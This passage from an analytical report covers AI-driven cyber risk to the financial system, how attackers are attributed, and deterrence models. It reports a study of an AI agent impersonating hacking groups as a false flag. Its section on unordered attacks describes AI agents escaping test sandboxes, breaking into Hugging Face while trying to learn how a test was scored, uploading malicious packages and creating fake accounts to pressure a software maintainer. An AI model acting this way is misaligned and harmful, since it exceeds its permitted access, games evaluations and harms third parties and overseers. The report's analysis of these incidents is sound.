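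The ESRB makes the strongest claim, calling the change a structural increase in systemic cyber risk for which no fully effective remedy exists. It expects attackers to have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term, but expects defenders to gain more over a longer period, as they have from earlier technologies. It also published three hypothetical scenarios, without assigning them probabilities. In the worst, a state attacks payment and settlement systems and then leaks its AI model so that criminals and activists join in.

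Bailey was more guarded in July. He wrote that success in a simulation does not show that a model can reliably attack a well-defended target. The best models still struggled to work reliably and covertly for long periods in realistic conditions, and they were expensive to run at scale. Their makers allowed only trusted partners to use the most powerful versions. As far as anyone could tell, people had mostly used them to find and fix flaws. Whether attackers or defenders gain more would depend on how fast firms get better at fixing flaws, which skills the models gain next and how soon criminals get hold of them.

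Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 set up after the 2008 crisis to monitor cross-border risks. In the summary of his August letter to G20 finance ministers, the FSB (2026) says that frontier AI (the most advanced models) may change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence across the financial system. Martin reports that in the letter Bailey called this the "most immediate concern" facing global finance, and compares it with the UK government's worst case, in which attackers overwrite the data on financial firms' hard drives. Restoring the systems could take years, and people who no longer trusted their balances might withdraw their money.

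There is less independent evidence than the number of warnings suggests. Bailey wrote two of the warnings, and the IMF note, the ESRB report and Bailey's July letter all rely on Mythos and the UK institute's tests. The ESRB admits that data on how these models perform in the real world are limited. The documents give good evidence that the models can do the work in a laboratory, but their account of what would happen to banks is a forecast.

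Some of the earlier reassurances now look weaker. The IMF warned in May that restricted access would not protect anyone for long. In the summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that AI developments were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. It singled out the growing sophistication of AI agents and of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

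### Attacks seen in practice

The best-described AI-run intrusion campaign is one that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic judged with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including financial institutions, technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a handful of decision points.

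The AI also made things up, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic did not name the organisations, so it is unclear whether the group got into any financial firm. The company could watch the campaign only because the group was using its service. No AI company would have this view of an attacker who ran an open-weight model on private computers.

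On 1 September 2026, Martin reported that companies such as Microsoft were issuing more fixes, but that nobody had yet observed widespread exploitation of the flaws. On 24 November, however, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

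On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The US government classes finance as critical infrastructure. But attackers can target a sector without succeeding, so the warning is not evidence that any bank lost money.

Fewer cases of harm to financial firms have been confirmed, and nearly all of them are thefts. They include the unauthorised payments that CERT-In described in India and the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. According to Binance, the thieves hijacked an AI tool as one step among many. None of the cases described here involves an AI-enabled attack that stopped a stock exchange, clearing house or major payment system, or that corrupted a bank's records.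 The two payment failures that Adrian and colleagues cite as precedents, at the Bank of England in 2023 and at the euro area's TARGET services in February 2025, were operational faults.

The harm seen so far is the kind that police and sanctions officials already deal with, in larger amounts. Systemic harm still appears only in models and scenarios. This is limited reassurance, because the autumn's rise was only about three months old when the FBI issued its warning, and an intruder who has altered records or is waiting for a better moment would not show up in any of these reports.

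### Could AI agents wage financial war?

A June 2026 article from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, makes a much bolder argument. It describes "AI-enabled financial operations", in which a state or its proxies would use AI agents to attack an opponent's markets continuously and at machine speed, to coerce the opponent or wear down its political will. Older financial crime was a series of separate thefts, whereas these agents would run many small operations together, watch how the defenders reacted and adjust.

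The important step in the argument is a feedback loop. The agents spread a rumour or place a burst of orders, prices move, other firms' trading programs react, and the agents trade on that reaction, which they could predict because they caused it. The article's example is a ransomware attack on regional banks that coincides with bets against their shares. The panic lowers the share prices, and the attackers make money from both the ransom and the bets. A state that wanted the disruption might continue even at a small loss.

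The article's evidence that this has begun is an episode in March 2025, when several Western financial institutions detected unusual algorithmic trading. The article says the trading suggested data poisoning, or tampering with the information that a model learns from or acts on. It also says "the details remain confidential", and it names no firm, attacker or market and gives no figure for losses. Outsiders cannot tell whether the trading was an attack, a rival's strategy or a software fault, and all three can look alike in the data. Yet within two sentences the article moves from describing the episode as "suggesting" an attack to claiming that it "demonstrates" financial warfare, which is more than an unverifiable report can support.

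The article also points out that one small, carefully chosen change to the input can fool a trading model, even if the attacker cannot see inside it. But in a live market the attacker has to get that change into the data, either by breaking into a feed or by placing orders, which costs money. Once a price is visibly wrong, other traders profit by correcting it, as the buyers did within minutes in 2013. An attacker who wants to distort prices for weeks has to keep overcoming those corrections.

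The article describes these campaigns as often impossible to attribute, but each new bet leaves more brokerage records. A state that only wants to cause damage can skip the bets and leave fewer traces, but then it pays for the operation and makes no money from it.

The state activity the article documents is mostly theft and extortion. North Korean hackers took more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, about $1.5 billion of it from the exchange Bybit, and gangs linked to the Kremlin have extorted hundreds of millions of dollars in ransoms since 2015. These cases are evidence that governments will attack finance for money, but not that anyone has used AI agents to manipulate a market continuously.

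Adrian (2026), in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, asks supervisors to watch for synchronised trading strategies, because firms whose programs behave alike will buy and sell together. A poisoned data feed could then fool many firms at once, and fewer independent traders would be left to correct the price. A campaign against a weak bank would also be more likely to succeed. The plausible form of financial warfare is therefore a short, well-timed attack on a market or institution that is already fragile.

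### Reasons to expect less

The main limit on what AI does for an attacker is that the methods are familiar. If ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all of the attacks that the UK agency saw in the autumn, a bank that takes them can still keep the attacker's chance of success low. By making attacks easier to attempt, AI mostly harms firms that lacked these precautions and had been lucky so far.

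Another obstacle for attackers is that banks and clearing houses run a lot of closed, specialised code that outsiders cannot download and study. The IMF considers this code harder to attack than open-source software, but expects the protection to erode quickly. Adrian and colleagues add that advanced models can now find flaws in code written in old and obscure programming languages that few human attackers read. Many banks' core systems are written in such languages. In poorer countries, banks that buy custom software from small suppliers may also wait longer for fixes. Closed code also does not protect the ordinary operating systems and cloud services it runs on.

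Defenders also have AI. By 22 May 2026 Anthropic had used Mythos to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software. Once somebody confirms and fixes a flaw, no attacker can use it, including those nobody could ever identify or punish. The FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, has told firms to consider automated defences that can keep up with AI-driven attacks. But finding flaws is now much quicker than fixing them. Many open-source projects lack the people to deal with thousands of reports, and not every bank can use the best models. The ESRB reported in July that Anthropic had withdrawn access to its latest models, citing US export controls.

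AI agents can also expose an attacker who wants to stay hidden. In one controlled test, Mythos escaped its isolated environment, reached the internet and then, without being asked, posted details of its methods on public websites. A thief whose agent did this would face a higher chance of punishment (*p*) without knowing it. This matters less to a gang that no police force can reach, and hardly at all to an attacker who wants to be noticed.

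## How attackers are identified and how long it takes

Few attackers post their own methods on the internet, as Mythos did in that test, so investigators usually have to build a case from whatever the attacker failed to hide. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes this as a process that reduces uncertainty without removing it, though many people think of it as a puzzle that investigators either solve or don't. Technical staff work out how the intruders got in, analysts then work out what sort of operation it was, and senior officials judge who was responsible and why. The answers tend to become less certain at each step.

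### Traces on the machines

An investigation usually starts with a sign of intrusion, such as a file that matches known malware or a connection to a suspicious address. Investigators then collect the malicious programs, the addresses of the servers that controlled them, and the time of each step in the attack.

Reused equipment is one of the more useful clues. Attackers tend to keep the same servers for several operations because replacing them takes money and effort, so a single address can link several break-ins. They also reuse code. Researchers were reasonably certain that the people who wrote Stuxnet had also written a spying program called Duqu, because the two shared modules that were not widely available. Hacking tools that anyone can download are much weaker evidence.

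Working hours and language can suggest where the attackers live. In 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American organisations. The officers' malware checked for instructions during Shanghai business hours and stopped at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. The same year the Russian security company Kaspersky found Spanish slang and Spanish-language settings in a spying program called Careto. But a careful attacker can work odd hours or change a computer's language. As Edwards (2017) points out, people can copy, alter, delete or invent digital records, although disguising an attack completely is hard.

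Some of the best evidence comes from attackers' mistakes. Hector Monsegur, a leader of the hacking collective Anonymous, once forgot to switch on Tor, which hides a user's location, before logging in to a chat system that the FBI had compromised. This gave the FBI his real internet address. Rid and Buchanan argue that one slip may be enough to identify an attacker, which reverses security experts' common complaint that defenders must get everything right while an attacker needs to succeed only once.

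Tracing servers may become a less useful way to identify attackers. *Fifty Shades of Darknet* (2026) studies I2P, an anonymity network, and concludes that technical attribution poses no credible threat to someone who controls malware through I2P's most hidden routers. The paper recommends identifying attackers by their behaviour instead.

### Habits

Investigators call an attacker's habits and methods its tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). MITRE, an American non-profit, publishes a catalogue called ATT&CK that lists hundreds of techniques and has a page for each of more than 140 groups. Skilled and persistent groups are often called advanced persistent threats, which is where names such as APT28 come from. One group might send junior staff a particular style of phishing email, then move between computers by remote desktop and install the same program each time. Few groups do all of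 these things in the same way, although many do any one of them.

Security companies sometimes disagree about which break-ins were the work of the same group. They also look at who the victims were for clues to a motive. In 2012 researchers found a spying program called Gauss that targeted Lebanese financial institutions. Observers suspected it was meant to uncover money laundering by Hizbollah, which would leave only a few plausible culprits. Motive is weak evidence by itself, however, and anyone planning a false flag will choose a target that the intended scapegoat has reason to attack.

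### Money trails

A thief has to move or spend the stolen money, which leaves evidence that a spy or saboteur can avoid leaving. Bank transfers go to accounts that somebody opened. Most cryptocurrencies have public, permanent transaction records, so analysts can follow stolen coins from one address to the next. If the proceeds of two thefts end up in the same address, the same people may have been behind both.

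Investigators can also follow transactions made before a theft. According to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, the analysis company TRM Labs traced the preparations for the Binance theft to about 36 hours beforehand, when the main operator received three small withdrawals from Tornado Cash. Tornado Cash is a service that obscures where coins came from. Investigators still need other evidence to connect an address to a person, and one launderer may work for several gangs.

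An attacker who corrupts a bank's records or stops a payment system leaves no money trail, unless they also bet on the result. The attacks that would do the most damage to the financial system may therefore leave less evidence than thefts do.

### Spies, intercepts and a photo album

Malicious code rarely reveals who ordered an attack, but an intercepted phone call or an informant might. In 1998 American officials discovered a long series of break-ins at the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies, which they named Moonlight Maze. The FBI struggled with the case until military intelligence staff joined it in early 1999. The new staff added intercepted communications and human sources to the computer evidence, and checked old overhead images to see whether suspicious buildings had recently acquired communications equipment. The combined evidence pointed to the Russian government with a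 reasonable level of certainty.

Rid and Buchanan think that only states can identify the most sophisticated attackers with high confidence, because only states have a wide enough range of sources. Private researchers can still learn a lot about an attacker. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley of CrowdStrike investigated the nickname "cpyy", which a hacker had used in several break-ins, and registration records connected it to a man called Chen Ping. Chen's online photo album had a folder called "office", and details in the pictures, including military hats, led Hartley to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Other security companies were more sceptical of this kind of research.

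### How sure is sure enough?

US intelligence agencies separate the probability of a claim from the quality of the evidence for it. "Very likely" means a probability of roughly 80% to 95%. "High confidence" means a judgement rests on good information from several sources, but it can still be wrong. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded in 2018 that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible for NotPetya, a destructive program that had spread from Ukraine the year before. On the British scale, that means a probability of at least 95%, so up to one in twenty such judgements could be wrong.

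Analysts produce these figures without a formula, so their expectations can influence the results. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who discover that a few local Shia activists attacked the state oil company. The investigators might assume that Iran had ordered the attack, even if the evidence did not support that conclusion.

More drastic responses call for more certainty about who the attacker is. A bank can block an address on suspicion, but a minister needs stronger evidence to order a counter-attack because a mistake would have more serious consequences.

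### The decision to name someone

A government that knows who carried out an attack may still not name them publicly. RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes a highly visible and damaging incident after which the UK government named nobody, although officials were confident which criminals were responsible. RUSI argues that Britain and its allies often delay, dilute or quietly abandon public attribution.

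Staying silent about who carried out an attack protects intelligence sources and avoids a dispute, but it also weakens deterrence because other attackers never hear about the case. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, quotes the Dutch government's argument that a state that must answer publicly for its actions will weigh its choices differently from an attacker who can stay anonymous. This argument assumes that being named harms the attacker.

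Officials often hint at who carried out an attack without accusing them directly. In October 2012 Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, described Shamoon, a program that had disabled 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. A few paragraphs later he mentioned Iran, without saying that Iran was responsible. The press took it as an accusation anyway. Rid and Buchanan would have preferred more detail, because it makes an accusation more believable, lets outsiders test and improve it, and helps other organisations protect themselves.

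Companies can publicly identify attackers sooner than governments. Mandiant's report on APT1 came out 15 months before US prosecutors charged officers of the same Chinese unit, and it contained more technical detail than the indictment. The report also had some effect on the group, whose activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level for nearly 160. Some experts have proposed an international body to take over this work, but Eichensehr (2020) argues that such a body should add to the current mix of governments and private investigators rather than replace it. Several independent accusers are more convincing than one, provided they haven't all relied on the same evidence.

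### From attack to accusation

The table below shows the number of days from each attack to the first formal accusation by the US or British government. The last column lists earlier claims, which were often right but did not commit either government to anything.

| Attack | Date | Formal US or British accusation | Days | Earlier claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at the Nasdaq stock exchange | Discovered October 2010 | None against a state | – | Press reports pointed to Russia in July 2014 |
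| Denial-of-service attacks on US banks | December 2011 to May 2013 | 24 March 2016, seven Iranians | More than 1,500 from the first attack | Unnamed US officials blamed Iran in January 2013 |
| False AP tweet | 23 April 2013 | 22 March 2016, members of the Syrian Electronic Army | 1,064 | The group claimed responsibility the same day |
| Theft from Bangladesh Bank | 4 February 2016 | 6 September 2018, North Korea | 945 | Security companies linked the malware to the Sony attack by May 2016 |
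| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | 15 February 2018, Russia | 233 | Ukraine blamed Russia within days |
| Denial-of-service attacks on Ukrainian banks | 15 February 2022 | 18 February 2022, Russia | 3 | – |
| Theft from Bybit | 21 February 2025 | 26 February 2025, North Korea | 5 | Independent analysts blamed North Korea within a day |
| Theft from Binance | 29 October 2026 | 31 October 2026, North Korea | 2 | A UK Finance director blamed North Korea on 30 October |

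The FBI dates the Binance theft to "on or about" 29 October (The Korea Times, *FBI says N. Korea responsible for over $6 bil. crypto theft*, 2026), so the last figure could be off by a day.

Accusations that used to take years now sometimes take days, but investigators have not necessarily become hundreds of times faster. The cases are famous ones, and they exclude unsolved attacks, which have no time to accusation. Several of the long delays also came after investigators had a good idea who was responsible. US officials were telling The New York Times by 8 January 2013 that Iran was behind the attacks on American banks, more than three years before any indictment.

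Legal procedure explains much of the difference. An indictment has to name people and withstand a trial, so prosecutors needed to identify individual Iranian contractors and, in the Bangladesh case, a North Korean programmer. The three fast accusations named a state or a hacking group, and no court had to examine the evidence.

Speed was also useful in those three cases. When Russian military intelligence flooded Ukrainian banks with junk traffic in February 2022, Russian forces were massed on the border and Western agencies were watching them closely. The US government wanted to expose Russia's actions before an invasion, and a White House official said such a quick attribution was very unusual. After the two cryptocurrency thefts, the FBI needed exchanges to refuse the stolen coins before the thieves could cash them out. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance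 theft*, reports that the FBI published the addresses holding the money along with its accusation. The FBI also had long experience with the group it blamed, and the United States had little diplomatic relationship with North Korea to protect.

Investigators in the Nasdaq case had none of these advantages. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2014 that they had found traces of several groups in the exchange's network, so they had to separate one intruder's work from another's. Nobody had stolen a large sum or halted trading, so an accusation could not have helped recover money or restore service.

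Lindsay argues in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that attribution gets easier as attacks get bigger. An ambitious attacker has to spend longer inside more systems, and so has more chances to make mistakes, while the victim has more reason to pay for a thorough investigation. That would explain why anonymous attacks online are often minor and rarely catastrophic. Rid and Buchanan similarly argue that there are too many incidents for the available investigators, so the amount of damage often determines how thoroughly they investigate.

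The table partly supports this. The largest theft has the shortest delay, but NotPetya caused billions of dollars of damage and took the American and British governments 233 days to attribute. AI may also weaken both parts of Lindsay's argument. If agents can do in hours what used to take a team months, a large attack no longer requires a long stay in the victim's network. And someone who takes a modest sum from each of 200 small banks might prompt 200 brief investigations, with nobody realising for months that they concern the same thief.

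### Wrong suspects and planted clues

In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into hundreds of American military computers. Some of the traffic came through the United Arab Emirates, and officials feared that Iraq was trying to disrupt the deployment. The FBI called its investigation Solar Sunrise. Within weeks it had traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and their mentor, an 18-year-old Israeli called Ehud Tenenbaum. Officials had suspected Iraq because the evidence seemed to fit the crisis they were already dealing with, although nobody had tried to frame Iraq.

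Sometimes there may not have been an attack. The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* calls this a false alarm, and gives the example of a worm that reached American war-planning material in 2008. Russian intelligence was the main suspect, but the worm was fairly unsophisticated, and some people thought it might have reached military networks by accident.

One of the most elaborate false flags yet exposed was at the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. During the opening ceremony on 9 February, malware disabled the event's website, wireless internet and other systems. Central Chronicle's *Deterrence With Imperfect Attribution* recounts that the attackers had copied features of earlier North Korean malware and worked through North Korean internet addresses. Some analysts blamed North Korea or China at first. Kaspersky then found that a fingerprint in the file,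 which seemed to match North Korean tools, was forged, because it did not correspond to the code around it. By the end of February, American officials had told reporters that Russian military intelligence was responsible, and in October 2020 US prosecutors charged six of its officers over this and other attacks.

Specialists already knew about such tricks. In *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks*, Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade (2016) had collected examples of sophisticated groups planting misleading evidence, and complained that few people understood how analysts reach their conclusions.

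The first impression of who was responsible was wrong in 1998, in 2018 and in the JPMorgan Chase case, and correcting it took weeks or longer. The accusations of 2022, 2025 and 2026 came within days, and each named a usual suspect. There is no sign that any of these accusations was wrong, but a false-flag attacker would choose a usual suspect to imitate.

### Can an AI agent impersonate a hacking group?

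Imitating another group used to take expertise, since the impostor had to learn its methods and then use them under pressure. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could imitate a group from a description. They chose three Russian groups (APT28, APT29 and APT44), China's APT41 and North Korea's Lazarus Group, and turned each group's public ATT&CK page into instructions for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. The model then attacked a simulated network defended by another AI agent.

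The researchers ran 20 experiments. Each of the five imitations attacked two networks, one resembling a technology company's and the other from a military exercise, and faced two different defending models on each. The defender had a 30-minute head start in each experiment. All ten attacks on the company network succeeded, and each took full control of 2 to 12 of its roughly 20 machines. All ten on the military network failed or ended in stalemate, mainly because its designers had divided it into sealed-off sections.

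The researchers then listed the techniques the attackers used on the company network and checked how many appeared in the imitated group's profile. For APT29, 80% did (33 of 41), compared with 71% for APT28, 64% for APT41, 60% for APT44 and 55% for Lazarus. Balassone and colleagues conclude that anyone with access to a suitable model can now run a plausible false flag, which undermines TTPs as evidence.

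Those percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how well each agent matched the other groups' profiles. Hacking groups share many techniques, so an agent imitating APT29 might also match much of APT28's profile. If it matched all five profiles about equally well, an investigator would have no reason to pick APT29. The percentages also don't account for the techniques the agents left out. By the study's count, the agents used only 4% to 34% of the techniques in each profile that were possible on these networks.

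The study's other results suggest that the agents resembled one another more than they resembled the groups they were imitating. In all 20 attacks, the agent began by scanning for machines, checking what services they ran and guessing passwords. In eight of the ten successful attacks, the agent took over Velociraptor, a program the defenders were using to manage their computers. None of the five profiles includes this tactic. Balassone and colleagues call the attacks too generic to distinguish one group from another.

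The agents also never used phishing emails to get in, wrote custom malware, encrypted their control traffic or destroyed evidence. Professional attackers do all of these things, and investigators often recognise them by how they do so. A supposedly North Korean operation without any of these would look odd to someone who had studied real ones.

The experiment has other limitations. Only one model played the attacker, in one software framework, although a preliminary test in another framework also produced recognisable imitations of APT28 and APT29. The attacking model also drafted the reports that classified its techniques, and a person then checked the reports. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which supplies AI security tools and built one of the defending models. The most important limitation is that nobody asked professional investigators to identify the attacker from the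 evidence. In a real case, investigators would also have servers, money trails and perhaps intercepted messages to examine.

The study therefore provides stronger evidence that AI will make attackers look alike than that it will help them impersonate one another. Looking alike is less dangerous for deterrence, because an investigator who sees only generic methods will say that the culprit is unknown, while a good forgery could lead a government to punish an innocent state. But the experiment does not rule out good forgeries by an intelligence service that uses AI to copy real samples of another group's malware, and the Russian operation in 2018 came close to a good forgery without AI.

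### AI on the investigators' side

Rid and Buchanan list investigators' skill, the time available and the attacker's sophistication among the limits on attribution. AI can help with skill and time. A model can read millions of log entries, compare a new program with thousands of old ones and translate hackers' conversations, work that used to occupy scarce specialists for weeks.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, thinks AI could make attackers either easier or harder to identify overall. It may help investigators make sense of complicated evidence, but attackers who use the same tools or copy one another's style would be harder to tell apart. Lohn calls these assessments preliminary.

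Models are less reliable at the final judgement of who was behind an attack. Balassone and colleagues cite an experiment by Mezzi and others in which language models gave inconsistent and overconfident answers to this question, particularly when they had few labelled examples to learn from. Overconfidence is a serious fault here because a minister can't easily tell whether a stated confidence of 95% is well founded.

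Companies that run AI models can now also provide evidence about attacks, as Anthropic did for the 2025 espionage campaign. A victim usually sees only what the intruder did on its network, while the AI company can also see what the intruder asked the model to do. Attackers can avoid this by switching to open-weight models, but those are less capable than the strongest models.

These changes make attackers' habits a weaker clue, so investigators rely more on money trails, intelligence sources and AI companies' records. Thieves will probably remain easier to identify than saboteurs, and governments with large intelligence services will keep their advantage over everyone else.

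### When nobody gave the order

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Most seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored. No person had told them to attack Hugging Face.

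Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. They discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests.

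None of these tests targeted a bank. But an agent that puts malicious code in a popular software package could reach many banks that use it, even without intending to attack the financial sector.

The machine and the operator were easy to identify in these cases because the developers had full records of what their agents had done. Much of the public account comes from the developers. Deciding whom to hold responsible was harder, because hacking laws generally punish people who mean to gain unauthorised access, and nobody at the companies had wanted the break-ins.

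Threatening the agent itself looks unpromising. In a July incident at the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the institute's later replays of the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce how often it attacked, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. The replays did not test a threat of punishment, but they suggest that a model's stated view of an action is a poor guide to whether it will take that action.

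A threat can still reach the company that runs the agent. The company gains nothing from an accidental break-in, so the question is whether the expected penalty outweighs the cost of preventing one. Let *b* be the cost of better containment and *r* the amount by which it lowers the chance of a break-in. A careful calculation favours containment if:

*r* × *p* × *C* > *b*

Suppose containment costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a break-in from 10% to 1%. If the company is certain to be held responsible (*p* = 1), a penalty of about $22 million is enough to make containment worth its cost. If it has only a 50% chance of being held responsible, the penalty has to be twice as large. California is trying a similar approach with its lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, which alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the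 Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

A company that discovers a break-in by its own agent often holds the best evidence of it, but a heavy penalty for the break-in gives the company a reason to keep quiet. Reduced penalties for prompt disclosure and much larger ones for concealment would weaken that incentive.

Suing the developer does little when a stranger has built the agent from an open-weight model. Investigators would have to find whoever started the agent, which is as difficult as in an ordinary attack, and that person might truthfully say that they had never mentioned a bank. A government could use the same excuse dishonestly. It might give an agent a goal such as raising foreign currency, leave the method open, and blame a malfunction when the agent robbed an exchange. The Russian officer who complained over dinner in Lin's example was in a similar position. If governments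 announced in advance that whoever runs an agent is responsible for what it does, victims would no longer need to prove that anyone ordered the attack, but they would still have to prove whose agent it was.

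## What deterrence theory says when the culprit is uncertain

Proving who was behind an attack can take years, and the basic inequality (*p* × *C* > *G*) has no term for time. Let *d* be the share of its weight that a penalty keeps for each year of delay, and *t* the number of years before it arrives. The threat then works if:

*p* × *C* × *d*ᵗ > *G*

Suppose an attack would bring in $10 million, the punishment would cost the attacker $30 million, and the authorities have a 50% chance of punishing the right party. The expected cost is $15 million, so the threat deters the attack. Now suppose the punishment takes three years to arrive and the attacker discounts it by a quarter for each year of delay (*d* = 0.75). The expected cost falls to 15 × 0.75³, or about $6.3 million, which is less than the attack would bring in. The threat stops deterring once the delay exceeds about 17 months. To deter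 the attack despite a three-year delay, the authorities would have to raise the penalty above $47 million or the chance of correct punishment above 79%.

Discounting future punishment by a quarter a year is realistic for ordinary offenders. Mastrobuoni and Rivers (2016), in *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence*, estimated an average *d* of 0.74 from reoffending after a large collective pardon in Italy, which had changed the sentences that different offenders faced. *Crime, Punishment, and Myopia* found even less patience among young Americans, whose offending hardly changed when they turned 18 and became subject to longer sentences. Neither study covers hackers or governments. Someone who can spend months on an intrusion is probably more patient than the average convict, although a government that needs foreign currency this year may not be.

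The United States took 945 days to accuse North Korea of the Bangladesh Bank theft. At *d* = 0.75, a penalty imposed on the day of the accusation would have had less than half the weight of an immediate one, and penalties often come well after accusations.

### A government with several suspects

The inequality also includes only one attacker. A government that finds signs of an intrusion at a clearing house may have several suspects, and may not be sure that anyone attacked. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this as a game between one defender and any number of possible attackers.

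Chance may first give one of the attackers an opportunity, and that attacker decides whether to take it. The government then receives a signal representing everything it knows about the event, such as the systems affected, the location of the servers and the style of the code. The same signal can follow attacks by different parties, or no attack at all, but with different probabilities. One signal means business as usual, and the government never responds to it. After any other signal, it decides whether to retaliate and against whom.

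A potential attacker gains from attacking and loses if the government retaliates against it, whether or not it attacked. Only the potential attacker knows how much it would gain. An attack harms the government, and punishing the culprit offsets part of that harm, for example by cutting short an attack still under way or by building a reputation that discourages others. Punishing an innocent party does the government more harm than good.

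The government can make three kinds of mistake:

- **False alarm:** it sees an attack when nobody attacked. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be after its voter database. The intruders were hackers whom the Michigan Democratic Party had hired to simulate a Russian attack.
- **Detection failure:** it misses a real attack. For more than a year, Iranian officials put Stuxnet's damage down to faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage by insiders.
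- **Misidentification:** it blames the wrong party, as American officials did when they suspected Iraq of the teenagers' break-ins in 1998.

An attacker cares about how much an attack *adds* to its risk of punishment. Let *q* be the chance that the government punishes it when nobody has attacked. The attacker holds back if:

(*p* − *q*) × *C* > *G*

In the example without delay, *p* was 0.5 and the expected cost was $15 million. If the attacker also has a 20% chance of being punished without attacking (*q*), attacking adds only 0.3 × 30, or $9 million, to its expected losses, so an attack that gains $10 million becomes profitable. To calculate *p* − *q*, Baliga and colleagues take the amount by which an attack changes the probability of each signal, multiply it by the chance that the government would retaliate against this attacker after seeing that signal, and add up the results.

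The government works out whom to suspect by Bayes' rule, which combines how often each party attacks with how well the evidence fits. Let *a*ᵢ be how often attacker *i* attacks when it has the opportunity, *h*ᵢ the chance of the signal after an attack by *i*, *f* the chance of the same signal when nobody attacked, *n* the number of attackers and *g* the chance that anyone has an opportunity. The probability that *i* is guilty is:

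(*g* × *a*ᵢ × *h*ᵢ) ÷ (*n* × *f* + *g* × Σ *a*ⱼ × (*h*ⱼ − *f*))

The sum (Σ) runs over all the attackers. Suppose there are two, a hostile state and a criminal gang, and one or the other always has an opportunity to attack (*g* = 1). A signal appears after 80% of attacks by either, and 5% of the time when neither attacks. The state attacks at 60% of its opportunities and the gang at 20%. The denominator is 2 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.7. When a signal appears, the probability that the state is guilty is (0.6 × 0.8) ÷ 0.7, or about 0.69, and for the gang it is (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ 0.7, or about 0.23. The rest is the chance of a false alarm.

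Suppose the state now attacks at 90% of its opportunities and the gang's attack rate stays the same. The table shows the results over 2,000 opportunities, half of them the state's.

| | State attacks 60% of the time | State attacks 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Signals caused by the state | 480 | 720 |
| Signals caused by the gang | 160 | 160 |
| False alarms | 60 | 45 |
| Probability that the state is guilty | 0.69 | 0.78 |
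| Probability that the gang is guilty | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The gang is now safer, although its own behaviour is the same.

How much safer depends on how sure the government needs to be before it punishes anyone. Let *y* be the value of punishing the culprit, on a scale where the extra loss from punishing an innocent party instead is 1. The government punishes anyone whose probability of guilt exceeds 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.5, it punishes anyone who is more likely guilty than not, and if *y* is 0.1, it must be more than 90% sure.

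A government that must be 50% sure of guilt before retaliating would not have punished the gang at 23%. The change matters when the evidence points more strongly to the gang. Suppose a signal appears after 80% of the gang's attacks, 15% of the state's, and 5% of the time when neither attacks. If the state attacks 60% of the time, the signal implies a 52% chance that the gang is guilty, and the government retaliates. If the state attacks 90% of the time, the chance falls to 47%, and the government does nothing.

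### Why one aggressor makes the others bolder

A gang that can expect to escape punishment will attack more often. Baliga and colleagues prove that if any one attacker becomes more aggressive, because it has more to gain or less to fear, every attacker attacks more often.

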